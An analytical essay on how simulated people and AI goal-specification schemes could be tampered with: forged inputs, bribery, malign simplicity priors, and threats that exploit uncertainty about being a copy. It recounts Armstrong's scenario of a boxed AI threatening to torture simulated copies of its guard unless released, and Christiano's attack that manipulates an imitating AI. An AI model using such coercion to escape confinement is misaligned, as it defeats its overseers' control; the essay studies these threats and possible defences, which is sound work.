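The gain from changing one vote depends on how likely that vote is to decide the result. On a committee of nine, the other eight members will split evenly about 27 per cent of the time (70/256) if each votes independently and is equally likely to go either way. Controlling the ninth member is then worth about 27 per cent as much as controlling the whole decision. With a million other voters, under the same assumptions, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 1,250. A rational outsider would therefore prefer to tamper with judges, arbitrators and small boards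 rather than large electorates, unless many of the voters are copies of one person in identical surroundings. A single forged news report could then change all of the copies' votes at once.

Hanson thinks that one vote per emulation would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible but would require intrusive monitoring. Speed-weighting would also give outsiders a new way to cheat, because slowing down an opponent's computer would reduce the weight of their vote.

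The sealed "safe" that Hanson describes would be an especially attractive target. Suppose one emulation wants to show another that a secret justifies her decision, without revealing the secret. Each puts a copy of herself into the safe, where the copies can talk freely. Only one bit comes out, which tells the second emulation whether her copy agreed. Whoever controls the safe can show that copy a forged secret, and nobody outside will see what persuaded her.

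### Bribery, blackmail and hacking today

Attackers already change what people see in order to control what they do. In two past attacks, competent staff did nothing because everything looked normal. Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant while playing back recorded normal readings to the staff. In 2016, thieves hacked the central bank of Bangladesh, ordered transfers of nearly a billion dollars, and got away with about 81 million. Their software deleted records of the orders and interfered with the printed confirmations that employees relied on.

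Paying someone who already has access can be cheaper than breaking in. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia. He had received a luxury watch and about $300,000 for information about the site's users. A technician at a hosting firm might accept much less for access to an adviser whose opinions move billions of dollars.

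Blackmail can work for a long time. In 1954, Soviet agents photographed John Vassall, a clerk at the British embassy in Moscow, in compromising situations, and he passed them naval secrets until his arrest in 1962. His colleagues did not know that his loyalty had changed.

These cases probably understate the danger to simulated people. A biological employee who refuses a bribe can report it and put others on guard, but a copy that the outsider has rewound won't remember the attempt. Vassall also knew he was spying and could confess, while a simulated adviser deceived by a forged report doesn't know it has been used.

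The comparison is misleading in the other direction too, because a computer can keep far better records than an embassy can. Hanson expects archived copies to help courts establish what someone knew and intended. If the hosting firm keeps a log of everything it meant to show the adviser, out of the outsider's reach, an investigator can compare that log with the adviser's memory of the report.

Hanson also expects emulations to agree to occasional tests in simulations they can't tell from reality. Emulations in unusual situations would then suspect a test, which he thinks would make them especially loyal. An outsider who offered an obvious bribe would then fail. But the tests wouldn't stop an outsider who made the harmful act look like routine work, and an emulation used to tests might ignore a real warning.

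Defenders can also reduce what an attacker gains from success. *Computing Under Occupation*, an older paper on computer security, assumes that a hostile force already controls most personal computers. It considers how people could keep working on them and destroy the economic value to the attacker. For a simulated adviser, this could mean having a second adviser elsewhere check every large purchase. In the first numerical example, tampering is worthwhile when the penalty is 30. If such a check cuts the gain from 100 to 60, the expected gain falls to 12, less than the expected cost of 14.

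### A simulated person who decides what an AI wants

Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, has made a proposal that would give outsiders a far larger prize. The problem he was addressing is how to give a very powerful AI a goal that people would be happy with. Nobody can write down everything people value, so the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested "indirect normativity", which means specifying a way of working out the right values and leaving the answer open. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to make this precise enough to be mathematics. In outline, it works like this:

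1. Record how a particular person responds to many inputs, and define a model of her as the simplest one that fits the records.
2. Define an imaginary environment in which the modelled person has a powerful computer and as much time as she needs.
3. Let her think there, perhaps for centuries, until she settles on a measure of how good an outcome is.
4. Give the AI the goal of scoring as high as possible on that measure.

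*Indirect decision theory* contains a compact version of the idea, in which the value of a world *w* is

*U*(*w*) = how good I would judge *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI only has to estimate what the person would conclude, so it doesn't have to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay critical of the proposal, compares this to defining a number as the count of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰. Nobody could count them one by one, but the definition is exact, and a theorem about primes gives a good estimate.

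Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He didn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

### Why everyone would want to influence her

If a very powerful AI took its goal from this woman's conclusions, her conclusions would matter to everyone the AI could affect. If a government would pay £10 trillion to choose the goal itself, even a one-in-a-million chance of doing so is worth £10 million to it. Penalties would also be a much weaker deterrent, because a government that succeeded would have the AI on its side and might have nothing to fear from any court.

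Well-meaning people may also want to tamper with the environment of an uploaded or simulated person, because they have reasons to care who she is and what she reads. A religious community may sincerely believe that she will go wrong without its scriptures, and parents may fear that her conclusions will leave no place for their children.

Much of this influence would come before the thinking started. The value-loading essay points out that decisions about the model and its environment are hidden ethical decisions. One of its examples is hunger, which makes people reason badly and give less to others. That is a reason to leave it out of the model, but knowing what hunger is like also seems to be part of why people sympathise with those who suffer. Whoever decides whether to include it may change what the woman concludes about poverty after three hundred years.

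The designers would also have to choose the person, the length of her reflection and the contents of her library. Someone could lobby openly for a certain book or tamper with it by secretly altering one paragraph. The effect on her may be similar, so the designers would have to guard against themselves and their friends as well as intruders.

The size of the change an outsider needs to make depends on how reflection works. If nearly all thoughtful people reach the same values given enough time, most interference will have no lasting effect. The value-loading essay considers this possibility but treats it as too uncertain to stake the future on. The essay also raises Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once someone optimises hard for it. If the woman ends up with values that are only slightly wrong, a powerful AI pursuing them could still produce a very different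 world from the one people want. An outsider with a small influence might then do enormous damage, but would find it harder to steer the result in a chosen direction.

The essay favours Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, which looks for agreement among the idealised conclusions of many people, or of everyone. Like a larger committee, this reduces what an outsider gains by corrupting one participant. But if all the participants use the same library, one altered book could still mislead them all.

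In Christiano's version, the woman may never run on any machine, so outsiders may have no server to break into. Even if her environment is defined so that nothing from outside enters it, she may use her powerful computer to work out what is happening outside. If she simulates a clever outsider in enough detail, that outsider can argue with her, offer her a bargain or threaten her.

The AI itself could be one of these outsiders, because it would score highest if she chose a measure that was very easy to satisfy. She would therefore have reason not to simulate the AI until she knew how to do so safely.

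In the LessWrong discussion *An argument against indirect normativity*, one participant hints at a related objection, saying only that it follows from combining the proposal with "basilisks", the forum's name for arguments in which just thinking about a powerful agent gives it a way to threaten you. Someone replying accepts that this is a weakness of the approach.

### Agents who simulate the human themselves

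*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011), published four months before Christiano's proposal, described another way for outsiders to get in. It concerns definitions that pick out a person by simplicity, as step 1 of the proposal does. The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. If the whole universe has a short description, the shortest description of a woman's behaviour may be a program that computes the universe and then points to her.

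That leaves room for a rival description, because an agent with far more computing power might be running its own simulation of the woman. The agent could predict what she would say, and if it could also alter her environment, it could control her answers without her noticing. A program that computed the agent's world and pointed to the agent's simulation would fit the records just as well, as long as the agent left her alone for the period they cover. After that, it could show her whatever would lead her to the conclusion it wanted.

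A common rule gives a program of *ℓ* bits a weight of 2^(−*ℓ*), so each bit saved doubles the weight. The rival description might be shorter than the intended one. Locating one woman in a vast universe takes many bits, while an agent that wanted to be chosen could put its simulation somewhere easy to describe. If the rival description were 20 bits shorter, it would get about a million times as much weight, and the AI would take its goal from that agent even though nobody in our world had tampered with a computer.

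More records wouldn't solve this. In a later comment in *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano argued that the fragility of minds makes it easier to specify a person precisely, because a slightly wrong model soon makes predictions that observation refutes. That is a good answer to accidental errors, but it doesn't help against an agent that reproduces every recorded response exactly and waits.

People still dispute whether distant agents could do this. To benefit, the agents would have to understand the rule that selects programs well enough to steer it. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, one participant says the argument works only if understanding the rule well enough to control it takes less computing power than using it, and isn't sure that such a gap exists. Another replies that such gaps are very common, since nearly every problem has both fast and slow solutions.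 But this problem may not have a fast solution, even if many others do, and the agents would also need a reason to care about our AI rather than somebody else's.

Christiano also warned that the modelled person might realise others were trying to work out her behaviour and change her answers in response. He thought a different measure of simplicity, or a more specific model of computation, might fix some of these problems, but he saw no ready solution to all of them.

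By the later comment, he thought other methods had mostly replaced this way of defining a person. Future designers might run an actual brain scan on an actual computer, so that nobody has to guess which program is meant. They would then have to protect the scan, the computer and everyone with a password to it.

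## Running copies to make a mind doubt where it is

An outsider can threaten a simulated person even if the computer running them is well secured. Someone who has an exact copy of the person can run it many times on other machines and tell the original about it. If the original can't tell whether they are the original or one of the copies, which is called self-locating uncertainty, a threat against the copies is also a threat against them.

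### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, the philosopher Adam Elga (2004) describes a villain, Dr. Evil, who is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon. The Philosophy Defense Force can't reach him, so it tells him in a message that it has built a replica of his base with a duplicate of him inside. The duplicate's experiences match his at every moment, down to reading the same message. The force will treat the duplicate well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the force never lies.

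Dr. Evil can't be sure that he isn't the duplicate, because both men remember the same childhood and both seem to be sitting at the controls of a moon base. He therefore can't rely on his base being safe or on not caring what happens to duplicates. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is as likely to be the duplicate as to be Dr. Evil, and that he should therefore surrender.

Elga argues that Dr. Evil can't settle who he is by trusting his memories. He compares him to O'Leary, who spends a night trapped in the boot of his car. O'Leary knows that he will wake briefly at one o'clock and again at two, and that by two he will have forgotten the first waking. When he wakes and remembers no earlier waking, he learns nothing about which time it is, because he would remember none at two o'clock either. Dr. Evil can likewise trust his memories as a record of Dr. Evil's life, but they don't show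 that he was the one who lived it.

Elga draws a principle of indifference from such cases. If someone is sure that their world contains several observers, or several moments in one observer's life, that feel exactly alike from the inside, they should give equal credence (degree of belief) to being each of them. With one original and *N* copies, the chance of being a copy is *N*/(*N* + 1), or 99.9 per cent for 999 copies.

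The principle covers only observers in the same world. Someone who wonders whether she has always been a brain in a vat is comparing the world she believes in with a different one, and Elga thinks she can go on considering the vat very unlikely. She can no longer do so once she is confident that vats full of brains in the same state as hers really exist. An outsider therefore has to convince the target that the copies are running, which is easy for a force that never lies but hard for an anonymous gang.

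The outsider also has to make the copies match the original's current state exactly. Suppose a gang has stolen an old copy of the pension fund's simulated adviser and wants the original to recommend the worthless mine. The gang's copies need all her memories since the theft, and they must see and hear exactly what she does as she reads the gang's letter. If the radio has just played her one of a hundred songs and the gang has to guess which, only about ten in a thousand copies will match her. With ten such details to guess, even a trillion copies would probably not include one match.

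### The argument from a coin toss

Elga also offers an argument for making the odds exactly even. A man named Al goes to sleep. Researchers toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, and duplicate him however it lands. In the morning Al and the duplicate wake up, and neither can tell which he is. Elga makes three claims about what the man who wakes should believe:

1. The chance of heads is 10 per cent.
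2. If he learned that he was Al, the chance of heads would still be 10 per cent.
3. If he learned that either he was Al and the coin landed heads, or he was the duplicate and it landed tails, the chance of heads would still be 10 per cent.

The second and third claims imply that "Al and tails" is as likely as "duplicate and tails". Tails has a 90 per cent chance, so each has a 45 per cent chance. The second claim also implies that "Al and heads" is a ninth as likely as "Al and tails", or 5 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for "duplicate and heads". The chance that he is Al is therefore 45 plus 5, or 50 per cent.

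To defend the third claim, which is the controversial one, Elga changes the story so that only Al wakes up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. The other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes then knows that the third claim's supposition is true. Elga says he learns nothing new about the coin by waking, since somebody was going to wake up feeling exactly like this however it landed.

In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson (2005) replies that having no reason to raise or lower a probability is not a reason to keep it the same. In his example, Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. Jane thinks there is a one-in-six chance that he rolled a two. Then she hears him celebrating next door, so she knows that he rolled a two if and only if the second horse won. Since she knows nothing about the horses, she no longer has good grounds for her estimate.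 Al's case is similar, because the man who wakes learns that the coin landed heads if and only if he is Al. Weatherson would let the man's credence spread over a range, perhaps from 20 to 80 per cent.

Weatherson also shows that the principle gives conflicting answers when there are infinitely many duplicates. In his example, Dr. Evil makes infinitely many duplicates of a woman named Morgan and writes a serial number in invisible ink on each one's left leg. He wipes their memories every fifty years, forever, and records the number of wipes so far on each right leg. If Morgan supposes that the number on her left leg is 57, then 58 of the possible numbers on her right leg are no higher and infinitely many are higher. The principle therefore tells her to be certain that the right number is higher, and the same goes for any other number on the left. But if she instead supposes a number on the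 right, she should be just as certain that the left number is at least as high. This counts against the principle in general, though it's little help to someone facing a gang with a thousand copies.

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario*, Azhar and Guth (2021) find Elga's argument circular because the claim about the coma case holds only for someone who already accepts the principle. They still consider equal credences very reasonable when nothing favours one possibility over another. *Against Self-Location* (2024) objects to the step from the coma case back to the case where both men wake. It allows that the argument may succeed, on a modest reading, as an account of how people naturally assign credences, but people often use the principle to draw important scientific conclusions.

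The modest reading is enough for an outsider. A threat works if the target finds the reasoning natural, whether or not it is correct.

Elga isn't entirely comfortable with his conclusion, because it means the fate of the Earth might depend on a "brain race". Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. On reading the message, he would think he was probably one of those brains and refuse to surrender. The force could respond with thousands of brains, and he with millions. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) also calls it somewhat unsettling that the principle favours situations with many duplicates. A lone upload would usually lose this race to a government, because the side with the most computing power would win.

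### When giving in pays

In 2007 Rolf Nelson suggested using simulations to restrain a dangerous AI. In his scenario, people might build an AI that cares only about finishing some long calculation and would take the Earth apart for more computing power. If they build a safe AI instead, it could simulate the dangerous ones they might have built and switch off any that destroyed its simulated Earth. A dangerous AI in the real world would then have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations.

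One reader of the proposal suggested payoffs like these, for an agent that must decide whether to comply with such a threat:

| | If it is real | If it is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | −10 | +10 |
| Defy | +50 | −100 |

Let *s* be the chance that the agent is simulated. On average,

complying is worth −10(1 − *s*) + 10*s* = −10 + 20*s*,

defying is worth 50(1 − *s*) − 100*s* = 50 − 150*s*.

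At even odds, complying is worth 0 and defying −25. Complying is better once *s*, the chance of being simulated, exceeds 6/17, or about 35 per cent. If Elga is right, a single copy is enough to make complying better, because it makes the odds even. On Weatherson's range of 20 to 80 per cent, complying is worth between −6 and 6, and defying between −70 and 20, so a cautious agent that compares the worst cases would still comply.

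The agent might care less about what happens in a simulation. Let *w* be the weight it gives to simulated outcomes, so that 1 means full weight and 0 means none. Complying is then better if

110*ws* > 60(1 − *s*).

With a weight of 0.001 and even odds of being simulated, defying is worth about 25 and complying about −5, so the threat fails. For it to succeed, the chance of being simulated would have to exceed about 99.8 per cent, which the outsider can achieve by running more copies. With *N* copies and one original, *s*/(1 − *s*) equals *N*, and the threat succeeds if *Nw* > 6/11. At a weight of 0.001, 546 copies are enough. Only a weight of zero protects the agent against any number of copies.

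Whether a weight of zero makes sense depends on what the agent wants. Torture hurts a copy as much as it would hurt the original, so a selfish person has no good reason to discount it. The pension adviser also cares about the people whose pensions she looks after. Giving in will ruin them if she is the original, but if she is a copy, her recommendation reaches nobody. For their sake she should act as if she were the original, and every copy who shares her concern has the same reason to hold out. The copies pressure her only through her fear for herself and, if she is kind, her concern for them.

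An AI's response would likewise depend on its goal. An AI that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones, but an AI that wants the answer to a calculation can get it inside a simulation, because the answer is the same there. Nelson's proposal therefore works only on goals that a simulator can satisfy and that are limited enough for its resources.

A safe AI couldn't simulate every dangerous AI, because too many goals are possible. Simulating a random sample would be enough in principle, but each dangerous AI might still think it unlikely that anyone had chosen to simulate it. A clever AI might also notice that its surroundings were too crude to be real, although one that had always lived in a simulation would have no reliable idea of how detailed reality is.

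### A prisoner that threatens its guard

In 2010 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, imagined a similar threat from an AI confined to an isolated laboratory computer. Its guard, Dave, can release it or switch it off. The AI tells him that unless he lets it out, it will create several million conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. Dave doesn't care about copies. The AI then adds that it will start them all in the situation he was in five minutes ago, let them live through this conversation, and torture only those who refuse to release it. It asks him how sure he is that he is outside the computer.

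Unlike Dr. Evil, Dave has no reason to think the threat is honest. The AI knows him only from a typed conversation, and one sceptic compared reconstructing his mind from that to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. Without a scan of Dave's brain, the AI has the same problem as the gang, but much worse. It might create conscious beings who believe they are guards, but Dave needs to worry only about those whose experiences and memories match his exactly. It is also doubtful that a sealed computer could run millions of people at high speed.

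Even if he believes the AI, Dave can reason as the adviser did. If he is a copy, he can't release anything, because his lever is part of the simulation. If he is the original, he could release a machine that has just threatened to torture millions of people. A guard who cares mostly about the outside world should therefore refuse. The original can also protect any copies by switching the computer off, unless the torture has already happened. An AI that could predict this response might never make the threat, which is a reason for a firm policy of ignoring threats.

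Another suggestion was that Dave should promise to start a brain race of his own. Once people have a safe and very powerful AI, he will have it simulate him in this same conversation, running far more copies than the boxed AI could, and give every copy that refuses a party and a blissful life. He should then expect to be one of these copies and to benefit from refusing. This helps only if he has good reason to think the promise will be kept, and an AI with more computing power could try to run even more copies.

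### A message to an imitator

In *Of simulations and inductive definitions*, published on Arbital (a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment), Christiano described an attack that doesn't rely on rewards or punishments. An AI named A manages someone's computer by predicting what the user would do and then doing it. On a random 1 per cent of occasions, the user decides instead. One day A receives a message recommending that it run a program, P, which would make *N* copies of A in exactly its current state. Inside P, another program takes the user's place and always responds to this message by choosing to run P. The sender adds that there is a small chance that an attacker has already run P, in which case A may be one of the copies.

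If A is outside P, its user would discard the message. If A is inside, the "user" would run P. To predict the user correctly, A has to estimate the chance that it is a copy. Let *ε* be the prior chance of an attack. If A counts the instances of itself that it expects to exist, it gets *εN* copies for every original, so

chance of being a copy = *εN*/(*εN* + 1).

If *ε* is 0.001 and there are a million copies, this is 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9 per cent. A then runs P, even though the chance that anyone had already attacked the computer was only one in a thousand.

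This way of counting goes beyond Elga's principle, which divides credence among observers in one world and doesn't favour worlds that contain more of them. But it has respectable support from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. Elga and *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* both put the probability of heads when she wakes at one third, as someone who counts expected wakings would.

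Rejecting this way of counting may not save A. Suppose it holds the chance of an attack at 0.001 and only then asks which observer it is. The chance of being a copy starts at just under 0.1 per cent. But A would also create copies if it ran P itself. If A runs P with probability *p*, the chance that copies exist rises to *ε* + *p* − *εp*. An imitator that runs P exactly as often as it thinks it is a copy has to satisfy

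*p* = (*ε* + *p* − *εp*) × *N*/(*N* + 1),

and the solution is *εN*/(*εN* + 1), which is 99.9 per cent again. A slight suspicion of being a copy makes A slightly more inclined to run P, which makes copies more likely and so strengthens the suspicion. With one copy instead of a million, *p* would settle at about 0.1 per cent.

Christiano suggested that developers could train many copies of A on spare machines but use only one computer for anything important, so that A learned to predict that it was on that one. They could also rewind A often during training and always return it to its real history, to teach it to ignore replays. A second system could alert the user whenever an action had even a one-in-a-million chance of being a disaster. It would be useful as long as it assigned at least a one-in-a-million probability to being outside a simulation. He thought future researchers could probably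 solve the problem, though he saw no way to rule the problem out reliably.

### Would the belief be a mistake?

Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes how a superintelligence on the other side of the universe could influence an AI without sending it a message. Suppose the AI's goal refers to whatever causes its sensations, such as the programmers at its keyboard. The superintelligence could run so many copies of the AI that the most likely cause of the keystrokes was the superintelligence. If the AI worked out that this would happen, it would start trying to please the superintelligence. The superintelligence might then gain control of everything the AI could ever reach, and simulating an early AI would take few resources. The entry recommends stopping most AIs from thinking about distant superintelligences. A commenter thought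 this futile, since even humans can imagine such scenarios.

The participants also disagreed about whether the AI would be making an error. One said that an AI nearly certain it was being simulated would be failing to learn, because after predicting a hundred times that it was in a simulation and being wrong every time, it should learn that it isn't in one. Another replied that the belief might be correct. If the AI could accurately forecast whether the superintelligence would run the copies, the superintelligence would have a reason to run them. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place.

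Remembering a hundred corrections can't settle whether an AI is the original, because an attacker can give every copy the same memories. If there were a million copies, the rule "assume that you are the original" would be wrong for all of them. But only the original's actions reach its developers, so they have good reason to train it to follow the rule. The first participant seems right about what to build, and the second seems right about why accurate reasoning alone won't produce it.

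QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval), a proposal for defining an AI's goal, has the same problem. Like Christiano's indirect normativity, it takes the goal from what a particular person would conclude. Her computer generates a gigabyte of random data, the "question", and she later saves an "answer". The AI's goal is whatever she would have answered if the data had instead been a question about what the AI should want. To work this out, the AI has to find the question and the answer in its model of the universe. Distant aliens, or the AI itself, could produce huge numbers of fake pairs that are easier to find, with answers that suit the faker. The designer proposes counting only pairs that existed before the AI did. This should rule out the AI's own forgeries, but aliens may have made theirs before the AI existed. A critic argued that in a large enough multiverse somebody will have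 faked every possible string of data. The designer wasn't confident of preventing this either, and suggested that some kind of cryptographic signature might help.

### Operators who might be simulated

An operator can't be sure of being outside a simulation either, and someone who runs simulated people knows that such simulations are possible. The online essay *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) argues that this gives the powerful a reason to treat the weak well. A future civilisation could simulate beings who believe they rule their world, and watch how they treat everyone else. It would introduce itself to the kind ones and give them extra resources in the real world. It would give the unkind ones less but wouldn't punish them harshly, because it might be undergoing a similar test itself.

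A very powerful AI might dismiss the possibility that it is being tested if it could prove that AIs like itself always defeat their makers, since nobody kind would then be left to run the tests. But according to the essay, testers could edit what their subjects believe about logic and mathematics, so an AI that knew about such tests couldn't fully trust its proof. In one example, a group of old women rule their world by magic, and whenever they reason from first principles, the testers make it seem mathematically certain that magic exists. If the women torture anyone, the testers secretly replace the victims with actors.

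The author expects an AI to think a test very unlikely, but argues that a remote possibility is enough to make it spare 0.0000001 per cent of the universe for humans. Suppose the AI sees a one-in-a-million chance of a test, and passing would win it a second universe as large as the first. Sparing a billionth of its universe would then mean giving up only a thousandth of its expected gain. A hosting firm would have less reason to be kind. If it could save £1,000 by neglecting an upload, the same one-in-a-million chance would justify treating the upload well only if failing the test would cost the firm more than £1 billion. The author also mentions rewards a googolplex times larger, but an agent swayed by such promises, however improbable, would obey anyone who promised enough.

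One critic doubted that the tests would happen, arguing that a civilisation that had already made its AI safe would have no reason to run them. If humans ran them only to influence an AI, that would be little evidence about what anyone else does. The author replied that a civilisation might have other conflicts in which one side feared losing everything and so had the same motive to run the tests.

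Even an operator who expected a test wouldn't know how to pass it. Another critic asked why the testers would want kindness to humans rather than to octopuses, or even to rocks if the testers were made of crystal. The author recommended kindness to all weaker agents, since the universe has room for them. But an AI that doubts logic itself can't assume that testers are more likely to want kindness than anything else, and the critic pointed out that beings who didn't evolve as we did might enjoy torture. If some testers reward cruelty, the operator faces another brain race and can't tell which side has more copies.

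An operator who is kind only because they might be in a test also resembles the merchant Trifonov, who was honest only as long as he profited from it. The operator's kindness would end once they felt sure that nobody was watching. The author suggests that someone inside each test should warn the rulers that they may be in one, but admits that the rulers might be unable to tell this warning from a victim's desperate pleading.

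## Whether commitments made inside a simulation deter tampering

A simulated person who can't keep intruders out may still have bargaining power if they need something from her. A gang that forges a geologist's report to deceive a pension fund's simulated adviser still needs her to sign a recommendation. A thief who steals a copy of a bank's former head of security needs the copy to say the password, because nobody can read it off a wiring diagram of her brain. Both women control their own output, so either could adopt a commitment, which is a fixed policy to respond in a stated way even if doing so is against her interests when the time comes. The simplest commitment is "if I detect tampering, I return nothing useful".

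### What such a threat needs

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling discussed threats that are hard to believe. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody supposed he had recalculated whether this was wise. The threat was persuasive by itself because people expect a country to defend its own territory. Going to war with Germany over Poland, by contrast, was a matter of policy, and threats of that kind can easily sound like bluffs.

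The adviser's threat is more like the one about Poland. By the time she notices the forged report, refusing to work won't undo the forgery, and it may cost her the job that pays for her computer. Her threat deters a tamperer only if four conditions hold:

1. She notices the tampering.
2. Her policy is fixed, so she will refuse even when refusing no longer helps her.
3. The tamperer knows this beforehand.
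4. A refusal costs the tamperer something.

Her refusal doesn't have to hurt the tamperer more than it hurts her. Slantchev (2014) argues this about credible threats in general, contrary to a common belief, in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes. If the adviser's host deletes her for refusing, she loses everything, while the gang loses only what it spent on the break-in. But the gang compares what it gets by going ahead with what it gets by staying away, not its loss with hers.

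The second condition is the hardest to meet by willpower alone. Derek Parfit imagined a man stranded in the desert, whom a driver will rescue in return for payment once they reach town. The man can't lie convincingly, so if he would see no reason to pay once he was safe, the driver can tell and leaves him there. A simulated person is in a similar position with anyone who can read her mind, because they can see whether she would really refuse. If she would, this helps her, since she doesn't have to convince them with words.

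Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's own freedom of action, changing future payoffs, and manipulating risk. The adviser could ask the fund to lock her account whenever she reports tampering, so that she couldn't sign anything even if she weakened. She could tell all her clients about the policy, so that she would lose their trust if she broke it. Or she could arrange for any alarm to start an outside investigation that neither she nor the gang could control once it had begun. But each measure relies on somebody outside the simulation, and a copy on a thief's machine can't ask anyone outside for help.

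### One attempt or twenty

Suppose a successful deception is worth 100 to the tamperer, setting it up costs 5, and each attempt costs another 0.1. The adviser detects tampering 95 per cent of the time and then refuses to work. A single attempt succeeds 5 per cent of the time, so on average it is worth

0.05 × 100 − 5 − 0.1 = −0.1.

The tamperer loses slightly by trying. But if the tamperer can rewind her after each refusal, success takes 1/0.05 = 20 attempts on average, and they can expect to make

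100 − 5 − 20 × 0.1 = 93.

The commitment may therefore stop an outsider who gets one try at the original, but it won't stop someone who controls the machine. That includes a thief who has stolen a copy and wants only an answer from it, such as a password. Even the protection against an outsider is weak, because with two tries the chance of success rises to 9.75 per cent and the tamperer makes about 4.6 on average.

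The adviser would deter someone who can rewind her as often as they like only if she detected about 99.9 per cent of attempts, or if each attempt cost at least 4.75, nearly fifty times as much as in the example.

These figures hold only if the attempts are independent and each has the same 5 per cent chance of success. As with the security chief's password, a tamperer who learns from failures may need fewer attempts, while one who faces a strong enough safeguard may never succeed. For the adviser, that safeguard could be a digital signature that she checks on every report. This check protects her better than general suspicion would, provided the tamperer can't interfere with it or find a kind of forgery it doesn't cover.

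### Answers that might be wrong

A tamperer who rewinds someone repeatedly also has to recognise when an attempt has worked. If the security chief stays silent whenever a request seems suspicious, the thief knows that the first password she gives is probably genuine. If she gives false passwords instead, the thief has to try each one at the bank, which may lock the account after three wrong attempts.

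A commitment to give wrong answers under tampering works better when the answers are hard to check. Suppose a rival firm steals an uploaded chemist and asks her which of several drugs is worth developing. She detects tampering about 95% of the time and names a bad drug whenever she does. After 20 attempts, the firm has about 19 wrong answers and one right one, and finding the right one could take years of trials. The firm could run a thousand attempts and look for agreement, since about 50 copies will name the right drug. But if the other copies all name the same bad drug, that drug will come up about 950 times.

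The threat works only if the firm knows her policy, but a firm that knows it will look for the less common answer. The chemist could instead choose among several bad drugs at random. The firm might then learn very little, but this policy is dangerous to her real employer, because every time she wrongly suspects tampering, she gives an honest laboratory a false answer that looks true. If she stayed silent, the laboratory would at least know that something was wrong.

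### False alarms

False alarms would harm honest clients even if the adviser's only response were silence. Suppose outsiders tamper with her environment on 1 per cent of working days, and she detects 95 per cent of real cases but also raises an alarm on 5 per cent of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, she catches 95 of the 100 days with tampering and raises 495 false alarms on the other 9,900. Only 95 of her 590 alarms, or about 16 per cent, are real. She refuses to work about one day in seventeen, usually because of a printing error or an odd coincidence.

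If the threat deters people, a smaller share of her alarms will be real. If tampering falls to one day in a thousand, only about 2 per cent of them will be, and her employer will start to question the purpose of the policy.

She could wait for a second, independent check before refusing. If it has the same error rates, about 78 per cent of her refusals will be justified, but she will act on only about 90 per cent of real tampering. A single attempt then succeeds 9.75 per cent of the time and earns the tamperer 4.65 on average, so the threat no longer deters even an outsider with one try. Anything that makes her slower to refuse weakens the threat to some degree, unless the extra check also catches forgeries she would have missed.

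Rewinding complicates her reasoning because it multiplies the occasions on which she faces tampering. Suppose 99 out of 100 operators are honest and each ask her a question once, while the other tampers and rewinds her until the tampering works, which takes 20 attempts on average. The honest operators cause about 5 false alarms in total, and the dishonest one causes about 19 real ones. If she counts every occasion equally, as someone who favours one third in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle might, she should think an alarm is about 79 per cent likely to be real. So she may be right to take an alarm much more seriously than she would if she considered only how few operators are dishonest. But the honest operators still lose 5 per cent of her work to false alarms.

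A graded response would disrupt their work less. On a first alarm, she could finish the report but mark it as doubtful, and ask the fund to confirm the geologist's figures by another route. She could refuse outright only when a decision can't be reversed. The fund would lose an hour instead of a day, and the gang still couldn't get a purchase through unchecked. This works only if the operator is honest and the client is willing to confirm the figures, which is true at the fund but not for a stolen copy.

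### Removing the commitment

An operator can rewind a simulated person to a time before she thought of a commitment, or edit the commitment out, much as OpenMind removed Emma's unwanted thoughts. A person might guard against rewinding by making the commitment before her scan, so that every saved state of her contains it.

Operators can also avoid the problem by choosing other people to emulate. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), pointed out that the creators of emulations decide which brains to copy and in what circumstances. If one person in a thousand never refuses anything, an operator who wants obedient workers need only scan that person and make a million copies. A commitment might protect the person who makes it only by making operators choose not to upload her.

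The operator may have to give up some of an emulation's usefulness to make it obedient. In the comments on Caplan's post, a reader recalled asking Robin Hanson why anyone would want a computer that copied human greed and laziness, and Hanson insisting that an emulation without them wouldn't be an emulation. Suspicion is likewise hard to remove without losing something else. The suspicion that helps the adviser notice forged reports also helps her notice a mining company's dishonest accounts, which is what her clients pay her to do. Making her less suspicious would probably make her worse at her job. The same change would do little harm to the work of someone who only sorts invoices, so the most replaceable workers are also the easiest to make compliant.

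### When the tamperer doesn't mind a refusal

Threatening to return nothing won't deter an operator who doesn't want the output. A sadist wants the victim to suffer, and a refusal gives him an excuse to continue. A researcher who wants to see how people react to a forged letter gets a result whether or not the person is fooled.

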